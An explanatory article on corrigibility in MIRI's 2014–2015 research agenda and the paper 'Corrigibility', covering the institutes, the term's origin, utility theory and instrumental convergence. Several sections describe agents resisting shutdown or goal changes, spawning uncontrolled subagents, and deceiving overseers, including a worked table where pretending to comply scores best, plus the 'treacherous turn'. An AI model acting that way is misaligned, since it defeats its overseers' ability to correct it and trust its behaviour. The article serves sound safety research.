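# Corrigibility in MIRI's 2014–2015 Research Agenda and Founding Paper

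## MIRI, goal-directed agents and the word "corrigible"

In AI safety research, an AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention, such as shutting it down or changing its goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the term in 2014 and listed corrigibility among the open technical problems it wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to work on. In the founding text, a short workshop paper titled *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI system that has no incentive to resist correction. The question rests on a claim they adopted from earlier writers, that an agent pursuing almost any goal serves that goal better by staying switched on and keeping the goal unchanged. They studied one small case, an agent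 with a shutdown button, and reported that no design they had examined met all of their requirements.

### The two institutes and the four authors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and decision theory, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI. He later came to worry that future AI systems might become far more intelligent than people and endanger them, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on that risk. It took its present name in January 2013, shortly after selling its old name and its conference, the Singularity Summit.

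Its programme narrowed at about the same time. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), its core goal from early 2013 was to help create a field of technical research on getting good outcomes from highly general AI agents, including self-improving ones. MIRI left most public outreach and contact with policymakers to other organisations and specialised in defining open problems. It began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by March 2015. Donors gave it $1,237,557 in 2014, about $250,000 of it from the Thiel Foundation.

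MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, including "Corrigibility". Most of its research effort that year went into attracting newcomers and making the material easier for them to learn. The paper fits that purpose because a reader can check its model by hand and it ends with open questions.

MIRI's staff called their subject Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that reliably benefits people. In *One medical expansion of MIRI*, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2014), told guests at a party that March that the institute had hired two full-time researchers, and asked long-time followers to mark the date: "MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." The new researchers were Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, the paper's first two authors. Soares had worked through much of MIRI's recommended course list before attending one of its workshops in December 2013. Fallenstein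 had a mathematics degree from the University of Vienna and was researching mathematical models of human and animal behaviour at Bristol University, according to MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Both joined in April 2014, about six months before the paper came out. By June 2015 Soares was introducing himself as MIRI's new executive director in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*.

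Yudkowsky was the third MIRI author. The fourth author, Stuart Armstrong, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford in 2006, then worked on geometry in Vienna and on computational biochemistry before coming to FHI in 2011, according to *Models of AI Safety*, a University of Saskatchewan notice for one of his talks. MIRI released his popular book *Smarter Than Us* in 2014.

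FHI was the younger of the two institutes and covered a broader range of subjects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and gathered philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study large questions about humanity's future. AI was at first one topic among several. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), a long-standing member, traces the growing focus on AI to a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that did much to bring the subject to public attention. While Bostrom was writing it, FHI hired Armstrong and then Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers. Sandberg lists making AI systems corrigible among the safety strategies that FHI researchers explored.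 He also lists making them indifferent to certain facts about the world, an idea that Armstrong had set out in a 2010 report and that the 2015 paper tests.

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it had shifted its priorities toward policy and public communication. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy declined to renew the contracts of the institute's remaining staff.

### Utility functions and the agents that maximise them

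Soares and colleagues took the paper's idealised model of an agent from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analysed rational choice under uncertainty.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with a higher number meaning a more preferred outcome. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For an action a and possible outcomes o, that average is

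E[U ; a] = Σ p(o ; a) · U(o),

where p(o ; a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

Suppose a shop uses a program to ship its parcels. The program's utility function assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that never arrives. The program can use either of two couriers. The fast one has a 70% chance of delivering a parcel on time and otherwise loses it. The careful one delivers 20% of parcels on time and 80% late. The fast courier's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the careful courier's is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. An expected-utility maximiser therefore sends every parcel by the fast courier, even though about three in ten will be lost.

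The shop's owner may be appalled at that, but the fault would lie in the 4 points given to a late parcel. Had the owner given it 8, the careful courier would have scored 8.4 and won. The definition doesn't guarantee that the numbers match what the owner had in mind, and the program follows them either way. Saying that it "prefers" the fast courier means only that the fast courier's total is higher. An incentive is a difference in expected utility, so the program has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the total. This makes the idealisation convenient for studying shutdown, because arithmetic can settle whether an agent has a reason to interfere with its own off switch.

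Soares and colleagues modelled agents as utility maximisers for convenience. They thought it quite likely that the framework researchers eventually use for corrigible reasoning would look nothing like theirs, and they raised the possibility of abandoning utility maximisation altogether.

### Why the scale of the numbers does not matter, until it does

One fact about utility functions causes much of the trouble in the paper. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes nothing about what the agent prefers. The reason is short. If s is a positive number and c is any number, then

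E[sU + c ; a] = s · E[U ; a] + c

for every action a, because the probabilities add up to one. All the totals stretch and shift together, so the highest stays the highest. Celsius and Fahrenheit work in the same way: the readings differ, and the hottest day of the year is the same day on both.

The table shows the parcel program with its original utilities, then with each one tripled and raised by 100, and then with the square root of each.

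| Utilities | On time | Late | Lost | Fast courier | Careful courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Tripled, plus 100 | 130 | 112 | 100 | 121.0 | 115.6 |
| Square root | 3.16 | 2 | 0 | 2.21 | 2.23 |

The second row leads to the same choice as the first, and would do so for any pair of couriers. The square roots still rank on time above late and late above lost, but the agent now narrowly prefers the careful courier. A utility function therefore determines how the agent ranks bets as well as outcomes. In the first two rows, a late parcel is worth exactly as much as a bet with a 40% chance of an on-time parcel and a 60% chance of a lost one. With the square roots, it is worth more. Only stretching and shifting the utilities leaves the ranking of bets unchanged.

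Suppose the shop adds a stop button and writes a second utility function for after it is pressed, which gives a higher number if the program stops than if it carries on. The pair could be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0. Used alone, either pair makes the program stop, since the two are the same function on different scales. The scale matters once the pair is joined to the parcel numbers in a single function. With the first pair, a pressed button is worth 1 to the program and an unpressed one is worth 7, so the program gains by preventing the owner from pressing it. With the second pair, being stopped is worth 1,000, so the program gains by getting the button pressed. Similarly, someone who merges a list of Celsius readings with a list of Fahrenheit readings can't reliably find the hottest day by picking the highest number, even though each list works by itself.

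Soares and colleagues turned this observation into their first two theorems and spent much of the paper looking for the right way to weigh the two functions against each other.

### Subagents

A shutdown button stops the machine it is attached to, but a capable agent can build or start other programs, machines or successor systems, called subagents. The parcel program might write a second program to negotiate with couriers, rent a warehouse robot, or install a faster version of itself on another company's servers. If none of these subagents responds to the owner's button, pressing it stops only the original program.

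Soares and colleagues counted self-modification as the same sort of problem as building a new agent, because an agent that rewrites its own code can drop the part that obeys the shutdown button. They therefore required a corrigible agent to create new agents only if those are also corrigible. This requirement turned out to be the hardest to reconcile with the others.

### How the word arose

"Corrigible" is a long-established English adjective that came into AI through Facebook. In May 2014 Yudkowsky asked his readers there for help naming a concept he had been discussing at MIRI. Robert Miles, later known for his videos explaining AI safety, suggested "corrigible reasoning", citing the dictionary definition "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed". He added that AI systems that did not meet the criterion would of course be incorrigible.

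Yudkowsky later forgot that Miles had suggested the word. When a writer on an AI safety forum credited the term to Miles some years afterwards, Yudkowsky asked why. He remembered coining it himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop, though he warned that his memory of such things was fallible. Another participant, who was 94% confident that the name came from a Facebook thread, searched and found Miles's comment. Yudkowsky agreed that Miles had invented the word, but asked people to distinguish naming the concept from inventing it. The writer amended the post to say that Miles had suggested the word for something already under discussion at MIRI. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had divided the credit between the two men in the same way in 2017.

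The dated comment establishes who supplied the word "corrigible", but the origin of the idea is less well documented. The evidence for it is mostly Yudkowsky's recollection and what colleagues believed. Armstrong's 2010 report on indifference also predates the name by four years.

The word's meaning became stronger between Miles's suggestion and the paper. In the dictionary sense, an ordinary spreadsheet program is corrigible, since anyone with the source code can fix it. Soares and colleagues required a corrigible system to at least tolerate correction by its programmers, preferably to assist it, and not to deceive or manipulate them. Later writers have stretched the word further, but in the 2014–2015 documents it describes a system that cooperates with correction.

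### The documents and their dates

The paper came out before both the research agenda it belongs to and the workshop whose proceedings contain it, so writers who cite it date it to either 2014 or 2015.

- 18 October 2014: MIRI released the paper. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper*, introduced corrigibility as a new problem area in Friendly AI research and reported that a workshop on AI and ethics had accepted the paper. The workshop was part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).
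- 23 December 2014: Soares and Fallenstein released "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests: A Technical Research Agenda". "Corrigibility" heads the list of its six supporting papers in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*.
- 25–26 January 2015: The AAAI workshops took place in Austin, Texas, and Soares presented the paper at the conference.
- 5 February 2015: MIRI released an annotated bibliography by Soares to accompany the agenda, with corrigibility as one of its six topics.
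- May 2017: Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, published the revised agenda as a chapter of the Springer volume *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*. MIRI had chosen the new title by July 2016, to distinguish the agenda from a second one, on machine learning, that it planned to pursue in parallel.

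## Where the agenda placed corrigibility

"Corrigibility" was one of six papers that supported a wider research programme. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the theory they thought was needed before building a smarter-than-human AI system. They called such a system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They asked how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since the first version will inevitably contain mistakes. Corrigibility comes under the third question.

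Soares and Fallenstein had no design for such a system and thought it too early for one. They took their model of progress from computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position before it. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal solution knows what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same sort of foundation for general intelligence. This interest in ideal cases helps to explain why the corrigibility paper analyses a perfect maximiser with a button rather than a program that was running in 2014.

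### Three challenges and six topics

The agenda's three challenges were highly reliable agent design, error tolerance and value learning, which was later renamed value specification. The agenda split reliable design into four topics, gave the other two challenges one topic each, and listed open problems under every topic.

| Challenge | Topic | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent design | Realistic world models | Naturalized Induction, Ontology Identification |
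| Highly reliable agent design | Decision theory | Theory of Counterfactuals, Logical Counterfactuals |
| Highly reliable agent design | Logical uncertainty | Impossible Possibilities, Logical Priors |
| Highly reliable agent design | Vingean reflection | Vingean Reflection, Löbian Obstacle |
| Error tolerance | Error-tolerant agent designs | Corrigibility, Utility Indifference, Domesticity |
| Value learning | The value learning problem | Multi-level World Models, Ambiguity Identification, Operator Modeling, Normative Uncertainty |

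The work on realistic world models concerns an agent that is part of the world it learns about. The standard mathematical theory of learning puts the learner outside the world, with data arriving through a single channel, but a real AI system runs on hardware it can affect. Specifying the system's goals is a related problem. If its makers ask for diamond and define it in terms of atoms, the system has to find atoms in its own model of the world, which may be based on quantum physics instead.

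Decision theory still has an unsolved problem. An agent should pick the action with the best consequences, but a deterministic program will take only one of its actions, so someone has to define what "would" happen if it took the others. The agenda's example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, where each player can cooperate or betray the other. A method that holds the copy's choice fixed while varying the program's own recommends betrayal, even though the two are bound to choose alike.

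Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. A person may know the full blueprint of a complicated machine and still not know which chute a ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows the blueprint also knows where the ball will come out.

Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict something smarter than oneself. An agent that builds a smarter successor can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It needs some other reason to trust the successor. The obvious reason is that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent's reasoning is sound, but for agents that use formal logic, this runs into Gödel's theorems on what a system can prove about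 itself.

### Why solving one challenge does not settle the others

Soares and Fallenstein imagined a superintelligent system, designed to cure cancer, that steals resources, damages the biosphere by spreading robotic laboratories and kidnaps test subjects. This system may be perfectly reliable in their sense, since it pursues exactly the goal it was given. Making such a system more reliable would only make it more effective at causing these harms.

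Even if a system could work out what its makers had meant, that would not make it pursue their goal. The agenda points out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Someone therefore has to build the agent to pursue the intended goal.

Error tolerance would let the makers stop this system after the first kidnapping, but they would still need a good goal to give it. The agenda's discussion of value learning opens by noting that even a highly reliable and error-tolerant design does not guarantee a positive impact. Conversely, a team without error tolerance would have to specify the right goal the first time, and the agenda assumes that early versions will contain mistakes.

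The remaining case is an agent that has a good goal and accepts correction but reasons unreliably. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people would probably not specify a superintelligence directly, but would build a generally intelligent system that then creates or becomes one. Whether corrigibility lasts would depend on how well the original system reasons about its successors. As in the subagent problem, but on a larger scale, an agent that cooperates fully with its programmers could still misjudge what its successor will do and hand over to one that doesn't cooperate.

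### The error-tolerance section

The authors observed that correcting an AI system in 2014 was simple because its programmers could switch it off and edit the source code. But a system on its way to superintelligence might acquire new hardware, alter its own software and create subagents, leaving the original programmers with doubtful control over it, especially if it had incentives to resist correction.

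Soares and Fallenstein doubted that confining a powerful AI system would work, and cited an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that finds solutions by repeated variation and selection, to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. If a simple search can use hardware in a way nobody planned, the builders of a much stronger system can't expect to list every way it could escape. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that people have to design agents with no incentive to escape, manipulate or deceive, and they added three open problems.

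The agenda calls the first of these problems Corrigibility. The question is what sort of reasoning suits an agent that is "incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways". The authors wanted an agent that reasons as if this description fits it and therefore stays open to correction while it runs. Corrigibility in this sense is a property of the agent's reasoning. The parcel program from the previous section is correctable only in the dictionary sense, because its calculations don't represent the chance that its numbers are wrong. The authors dismissed both penalties for deception and simple uncertainty about values as ways to produce such reasoning, for reasons the corrigibility paper explains at more length.

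According to the agenda, a formal version of corrigibility remained out of reach, and research was concentrating on toy problems, chiefly the shutdown problem, in the hope that insights would carry over. For discussion, the text cites "Soares and Fallenstein (2015)", but that entry in the reference list is a paper on logical uncertainty, and the list omits "Corrigibility".

The Utility Indifference problem generalises the shutdown problem. The goal is to find a utility function whose maximiser switches its preferences on demand and has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. Shutdown is the case where the new preferences favour stopping, but the makers might equally want to replace a parcel program's goal with a different shipping goal. Armstrong's technique of the same name cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose by the switch. The authors considered it a partial but unsatisfactory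 solution.

Domesticity is the problem of giving an agent a safe incentive to have a low impact on the world. The difficulties the agenda describes are mostly about defining "impact". An agent cannot follow an instruction not to affect the physical world, because its own memory chips are physical. An instruction to use only its own hardware does not stop it from using its motherboard as a radio. An instruction to avoid big changes is also difficult, because the programmers read what the agent produces, act on it, and influence the world in chaotic ways.

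Suppose the parcel program's owner subtracts points for every change the program makes to the world. Each delivery changes something for the customer, so the owner has to decide which changes count. If the deduction is large, the program's best course may be to ship nothing. But shipping nothing also has effects, because customers complain and the owner hires someone else or closes the shop. The owner therefore needs a baseline for measuring the program's impact, even when it is idle.

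Low impact and corrigibility are also separate properties. An agent could satisfy a low-impact rule and still disable its off switch, if doing so changes little else, and a corrigible agent could do a great deal of damage before anyone pressed the button. A designer would want both, since limiting impact gives people time to notice a mistake and corrigibility lets them correct it. MIRI's researchers returned to low impact in their second agenda, on machine learning. Taylor (2016) asked how to codify an instruction such as finding a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic", and cited the corrigibility paper for examples of natural-looking objectives that reward the wrong behaviour.

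### How the authors chose their problems

Soares and Fallenstein required each problem in the agenda to be tractable, uncrowded, and focused. A tractable problem was concrete enough for someone to make progress on it immediately. They left out program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, because a lively community was already working on it, though they considered it absolutely crucial. A focused problem was useful for building aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent ones. They feared that people might learn to build very capable systems before learning to build trustworthy ones, and that competing teams would then cut corners.

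Corrigibility passes the focus test more easily than most of the agenda's topics. MIRI conceded that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people like general AI theory, and that progress on them could make intelligent systems of every kind easier to design, but replied that it would make aligned systems "drastically" easier to design. Corrigibility doesn't need that argument, because a method for keeping an agent open to correction adds little to what the agent can do. The topic was also clearly uncrowded, as the field had only had a name for it since May. It was harder to know in advance whether it was tractable.

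The remaining test is the most distinctive, and in 2014 the authors explained it using corrigibility as their example. They expected smarter-than-human systems to do much of the work of developing superintelligence. Since the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, researchers had thought that a smart enough machine could improve itself. If so, people should focus on the research that they can't safely hand over to machines.

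Some AI research can be left to AI systems. An agent with almost any goal benefits from better vision and language skills, so it has an incentive to make real improvements in computer vision and language processing. But an agent with incentives to manipulate and deceive its makers gains nothing by showing them how to remove those incentives. The agenda therefore argues that the design of corrigible reasoning "can hardly be delegated" to such agents, and that people have to understand it first.

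Soares (2015) restated the argument in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a March 2015 piece for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He wrote that a human-level AI system will have the ability and the incentive to improve its machine vision, but if its preferences are wrong, it may never have an incentive to fix them. Corrigibility was the first of his two examples of problems that MIRI would study.

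The argument depends on the helper having an incentive to deceive. If people could build a capable research assistant without that incentive, this reason for refusing its help would disappear. The agenda allowed that people could delegate parts of the problem to early smarter-than-human systems if they could trust the resulting research enough. One might also reply that deceit is less dangerous in mathematics, because a person can check a proof about utility functions line by line without trusting whoever wrote it.

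That reply is limited, because a valid proof can't show that its assumptions describe what people mean by a corrigible agent. Soares and Fallenstein's second reason against delegation covers this case. They thought it risky to delegate a task before understanding what the task is. A machine could search for better approximations to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. But it would have been difficult to ask a machine for good ways to update probabilities before anyone understood Bayesian reasoning. This reason applies even to a perfectly honest helper and seems the stronger of the two, though it is less specific to corrigibility because it covers any poorly understood problem.

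### What changed in the revision

The 2014 text ends with a discussion in five parts, the first headed "Research that Cannot be Delegated". In the revised agenda, Soares and Fallenstein dropped that heading and moved the argument to a new part of the introduction, "Why These Problems?", where they listed four tests: a problem should be tractable, uncrowded, focused, and impossible to outsource to the forerunners of the AI system that people eventually want to build.

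They also changed the example from "corrigibility research" in 2014 to "error-tolerant agent design" in the revision, and strengthened the claim around it. The earlier version ruled out delegating the design of corrigible reasoning to agents with incentives to deceive. The revision rules out safely delegating any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with such incentives, and includes error tolerance in a parenthesis. On that view, error tolerance matters for delegating other problems too, because people have to remove the incentive to deceive before they can safely give such an agent any problem. They still contrasted error tolerance with computer vision and language processing, where they thought a capable enough automated engineer could make robust contributions even if its own abilities in those fields were lacking at first.

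The revision removed one more prominent mention of corrigibility. In 2014, the authors justified their early start by asking readers to imagine the chagrin if, in a few decades, people urgently needed "a mature theory of corrigibility" and the field had made no progress. The revised passage makes the same case for starting early but refers to a formal understanding of AI alignment in general. A separate part on whether the work might prove irrelevant shrank to a sentence.

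The heading "The Value Learning Problem" became "Value Specification", though the text beneath it still uses the phrase "value learning problem". The new heading fits the contents better, since learning is only one way to specify a goal. The revision also toned down the claim that progress in theory would make aligned systems drastically easier to design, changing it to "markedly" easier, and added that it was unclear whether anyone could fully solve the problems.

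The revision kept the error-tolerance section almost word for word, with the same three problems and misdirected reference. It therefore gives little evidence that the authors changed their minds about corrigibility as a technical question. They did change how often they used corrigibility to represent the whole enterprise.

### A page of the agenda

Going by length alone, corrigibility was a minor topic in the 2014 agenda. Error tolerance takes up about one of the agenda's roughly eleven pages, compared with about six for reliable agent design, and accounts for three of its fifteen problems.

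The agenda at least partly explained the imbalance by stating that reliable agent design gave rise to the largest number of tractable research questions. The space given to each topic therefore reflects how many questions MIRI could already pose more than how important the topic was. Corrigibility was much more prominent where the agenda discussed importance. The delegation argument depended on it, and it was the theory MIRI most feared lacking.

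*Corrigibility* came first in the list of supporting papers that MIRI released with the agenda because it was finished first, so its position is little evidence of its importance. The list follows the order in which MIRI issued the papers. MIRI's later page for the agenda follows the order of the topics and lists the paper fifth.

MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) describes corrigibility as a "mid-level priority" in 2015 and value learning as a low one. MIRI's researchers tried to build better models of corrigible agents and fixed minor defects in their understanding, but they achieved no big breakthroughs. MIRI graded each area every year against its own forecast, and its *2016 in review* (2017) has the grades for 2015 and 2016.

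| Area | 2015 forecast | 2015 progress | 2016 forecast | 2016 progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world models | modest | sizable | sizable | sizable |
| Decision theory | modest | modest | modest | modest |
| Vingean reflection | modest | modest | limited | modest to strong |
| Error tolerance | modest | limited | modest | limited |
| Value specification | limited | limited | modest | weak to modest |

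Error tolerance was the only area that fell short in both years. MIRI graded its own work on a vague scale, but it had little reason to understate its progress.

The shortfall bears on the tractability test. In its review of 2015, MIRI suggested that corrigibility might be less tractable than its researchers had thought, or that it might have to wait for progress elsewhere, particularly in logical uncertainty. An agent should be able to treat its operators as people who haven't worked out all the implications of their own preferences, and nobody had a good formal model of such people. If corrigibility did have to wait, the pages on reliable agent design were partly groundwork for it, and the page count understates how much of the agenda served corrigibility.

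MIRI had intended to do more in 2016. Its second agenda focused on error tolerance and value specification, but the work was still very preliminary. The researchers spent much of the middle and later part of the year writing up earlier results, and Soares came to regard that use of time as one of MIRI's main mistakes that year.

### The proposal for a corrigibility project

MIRI also tried to have corrigibility studied at a university. In *Corrigibility in AI systems*, Stuart Russell and Patrick LaVictoire proposed a two-year project at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell, a professor of computer science there and co-author of the standard AI textbook, would lead it. LaVictoire, a mathematician on MIRI's staff, would give it a tenth of his time, and a postdoctoral researcher would do most of the work. The proposal is undated, but they must have written it between March 2015, when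 LaVictoire joined MIRI, and MIRI's *February 2016 Newsletter* (2016), which reported a grant for the work.

Russell and LaVictoire planned three phases. In the first, they would develop a mathematical framework in which the agent is part of its environment, together with its hardware, its operators and the channel that delivers its rewards. The usual models in AI can't represent the behaviour that worried them. Those models take the utility function as given, when the question is which function to write, and they place the source of reward outside the environment, so an agent can't seize control of it even in principle. This phase applies the agenda's topic of realistic world models to corrigibility. They hoped to have a minimal version of the framework by summer 2016.

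The second phase would turn intuitive claims into theorems about when an agent has incentives to resist correction and when a designer can remove them. The researchers would start from the shutdown problem and extend it to environments the agent can only partly observe. They also wanted to analyse subagents properly. In their example, an automated scientist spread over many computers shuts down when its operators tell it to, but leaves behind uncontrolled subagents that keep running the laboratories.

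Russell and LaVictoire had already hypothesised that an agent might cooperate with being shut down if it tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing for certain what that utility is. People press a shutdown button because the agent's goal is making it behave badly, so the press is evidence that the goal is wrong. They proposed to prove the hypothesis or show that such cooperation is impossible, though the 2014 agenda had been sceptical of relying on uncertainty about values.

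They added a case that a good goal doesn't solve, which they called the idealist problem. A robot that has learned to care about relieving human suffering ignores its operators' latest command and sets off for a distant country in a humanitarian crisis. This is admirable in one sense, but plainly not corrigible. The robot would also need to confirm that an order comes from an authorised operator and that nobody is forcing the operator to give it.

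In the third phase they would write small software examples of agents that resist correction in dangerous ways, and at least one template for a simple agent that doesn't. They treated a general method as a stretch goal because it was not yet clear whether such systems were possible even in principle. This caution was consistent with "Corrigibility", which had left the problem open.

The budget was $200,000, including $135,000 for the postdoctoral researcher. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley awarded $75,000. MIRI could not fill the research post in time and cancelled the project. Russell later received a large grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose subjects included corrigibility.

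## The claim that agents resist correction by default

MIRI's case for working on corrigibility early assumed that a capable agent has incentives to deceive its makers. Soares and colleagues argued for this on the first page of "Corrigibility". They claimed that almost all expected-utility maximisers have an incentive to resist correction by default if their programmers regard their goal as wrong. "By default" here means unless the designers remove that incentive.

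### Why a maximiser protects its goal

Let U be the agent's utility function and U∗ the function its programmers would now like it to have. The agent can let them make the change or try to prevent it. It compares the two futures by U, because U is the function it has at the moment of choosing. An agent that picks every action for the sake of U will score at least as well on U as an equally capable agent that picks its actions for the sake of U∗. So

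(U-score if the agent keeps U) ≥ (U-score if it switches to U∗),

and the two sides are equal only when U∗ happens to recommend actions that are just as good by U. The gap between them is what the agent gains by preventing the switch. If prevention costs less than that, a maximiser prevents it.

Suppose the parcel program has 1,000 parcels left to send. It uses the fast courier, which has an expected score of 7 points a parcel, or 7,000 in all. The owner now wants to raise the value of a late parcel from 4 points to 8, which would make the program switch to the careful courier. Under the current values, the careful courier's expected score is 5.2 points a parcel, or 5,200 in all. The change would therefore lower the expected score by 1,800 points under those values, so the program has a reason to prevent it whenever doing so would lose fewer than 1,800 points.

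Explaining the mistake to the program doesn't help. It may know that the owner always meant late parcels to count for 8, but its utility function counts only parcels, so none of the totals changes. If anything, the explanation gives the program more reason to expect that someone will try to change it.

Soares and colleagues treated shutdown as a crude form of correction, and the same reasoning applies to it. A program that stops delivers nothing more and forgoes all 7,000 points. But this assumes that no other program with the same numbers and the same skill will deliver the remaining parcels. If the owner hands them to such a program, they still bring in 7,000 points. The first program then loses nothing by stopping, because its numbers give the same points whichever program makes the deliveries.

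### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The argument came to MIRI mainly from two earlier writers. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. They included protecting their utility functions from modification, protecting themselves from harm and acquiring resources.

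In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, Omohundro chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. A robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so being turned off rates very low by its own values, and it will act to prevent it. He also gave a reason to expect advanced systems to be utility maximisers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and other agents can take its money by offering it trades. Omohundro thought a self-improving system would find and remove every such weakness in itself, and in the limit would behave as expected utility theory describes.

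Soares and colleagues didn't need that last step because they assumed a maximiser for convenience. Applying their conclusion to real systems does require something like that step, and it is open to dispute. Tarsney (2025) made the same assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* but was sceptical of the argument that optimisation pushes agents toward being maximisers.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People with very different aims file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His list of convergent goals begins with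 self-preservation and "goal-content integrity", which means preserving one's final goals. Soares and colleagues credited Omohundro with the latter phrase, but it is Bostrom's heading for an idea that both men had. Bostrom considered goal preservation more fundamental than self-preservation for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. The parcel program that another program can replace is a small example of this.

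Both writers listed exceptions. Omohundro mentioned a utility function that refers to its own stored value, and one that takes up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting the unused parts. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge even when revenge harms it, and let its rivals see this so that they leave it alone. Bostrom added that other parties may have preferences about what an agent's goals are. In each case the goal affects the outcome in some way other than through the agent's choice of actions, because it occupies space or because someone else can see it. The inequality above leaves out these effects.

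These exceptions are more realistic than they seem for an AI system whose makers examine it. If the owner would scrap a parcel program that undervalued late parcels, the program might do better by adopting the owner's numbers than by keeping its own, and better still by only appearing to adopt them.

### Why the authors expected deception

An agent that knows its programmers want U∗ can predict that they will correct it once they notice it is maximising U. Openly refusing correction would alert them while they can still act. Soares and colleagues therefore expected the agent to have incentives to manipulate and deceive its programmers as well as to resist them, since it does well if they believe that U and U∗ are the same.

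As an example with invented figures, suppose the owner will watch the next 100 parcels and change the program's numbers if it still uses the fast courier. Suppose too that the program has a 30% chance of blocking the change if it tries openly.

| What the program does | Expected points by its present numbers |
|---|---|
| Accepts the change | 1,000 × 5.2 = 5,200 |
| Refuses openly | 0.3 × 7,000 + 0.7 × 5,200 = 5,740 |
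| Uses the careful courier for 100 parcels, then the fast one | 100 × 5.2 + 900 × 7 = 6,820 |

Deceiving the owner earns the most points, even though the program has no preference for deceit, because its scoring gives no weight to honesty. If the owner watched 900 parcels, however, pretending would bring 5,380 points and openly refusing would be the better choice. Pretending would still beat accepting the change, as it always will unless the owner watches every parcel.

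In the extreme case, an agent maximises U∗ only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, then switches to maximising U. Soares and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a footnote, using Bostrom's term "treacherous turn". If they are right that this can happen, good behaviour by a system that knows people are watching is weak evidence about its goals.

A utility function alone doesn't make an agent resist correction. The agent also has to represent what its overseers believe, predict how they will react, and value results that come after they stop watching. Soares and colleagues said the problem arises only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as manipulating its programmers.

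### How many goals "almost all" covers

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the convergence thesis while assuming as little as possible about what an agent wants. Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random without favouring any outcome, and worked out which choices would tend to be rational for Sia given those desires. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, so there is no convergence. Biases of the kind Bostrom described appear when one decision leads to another.

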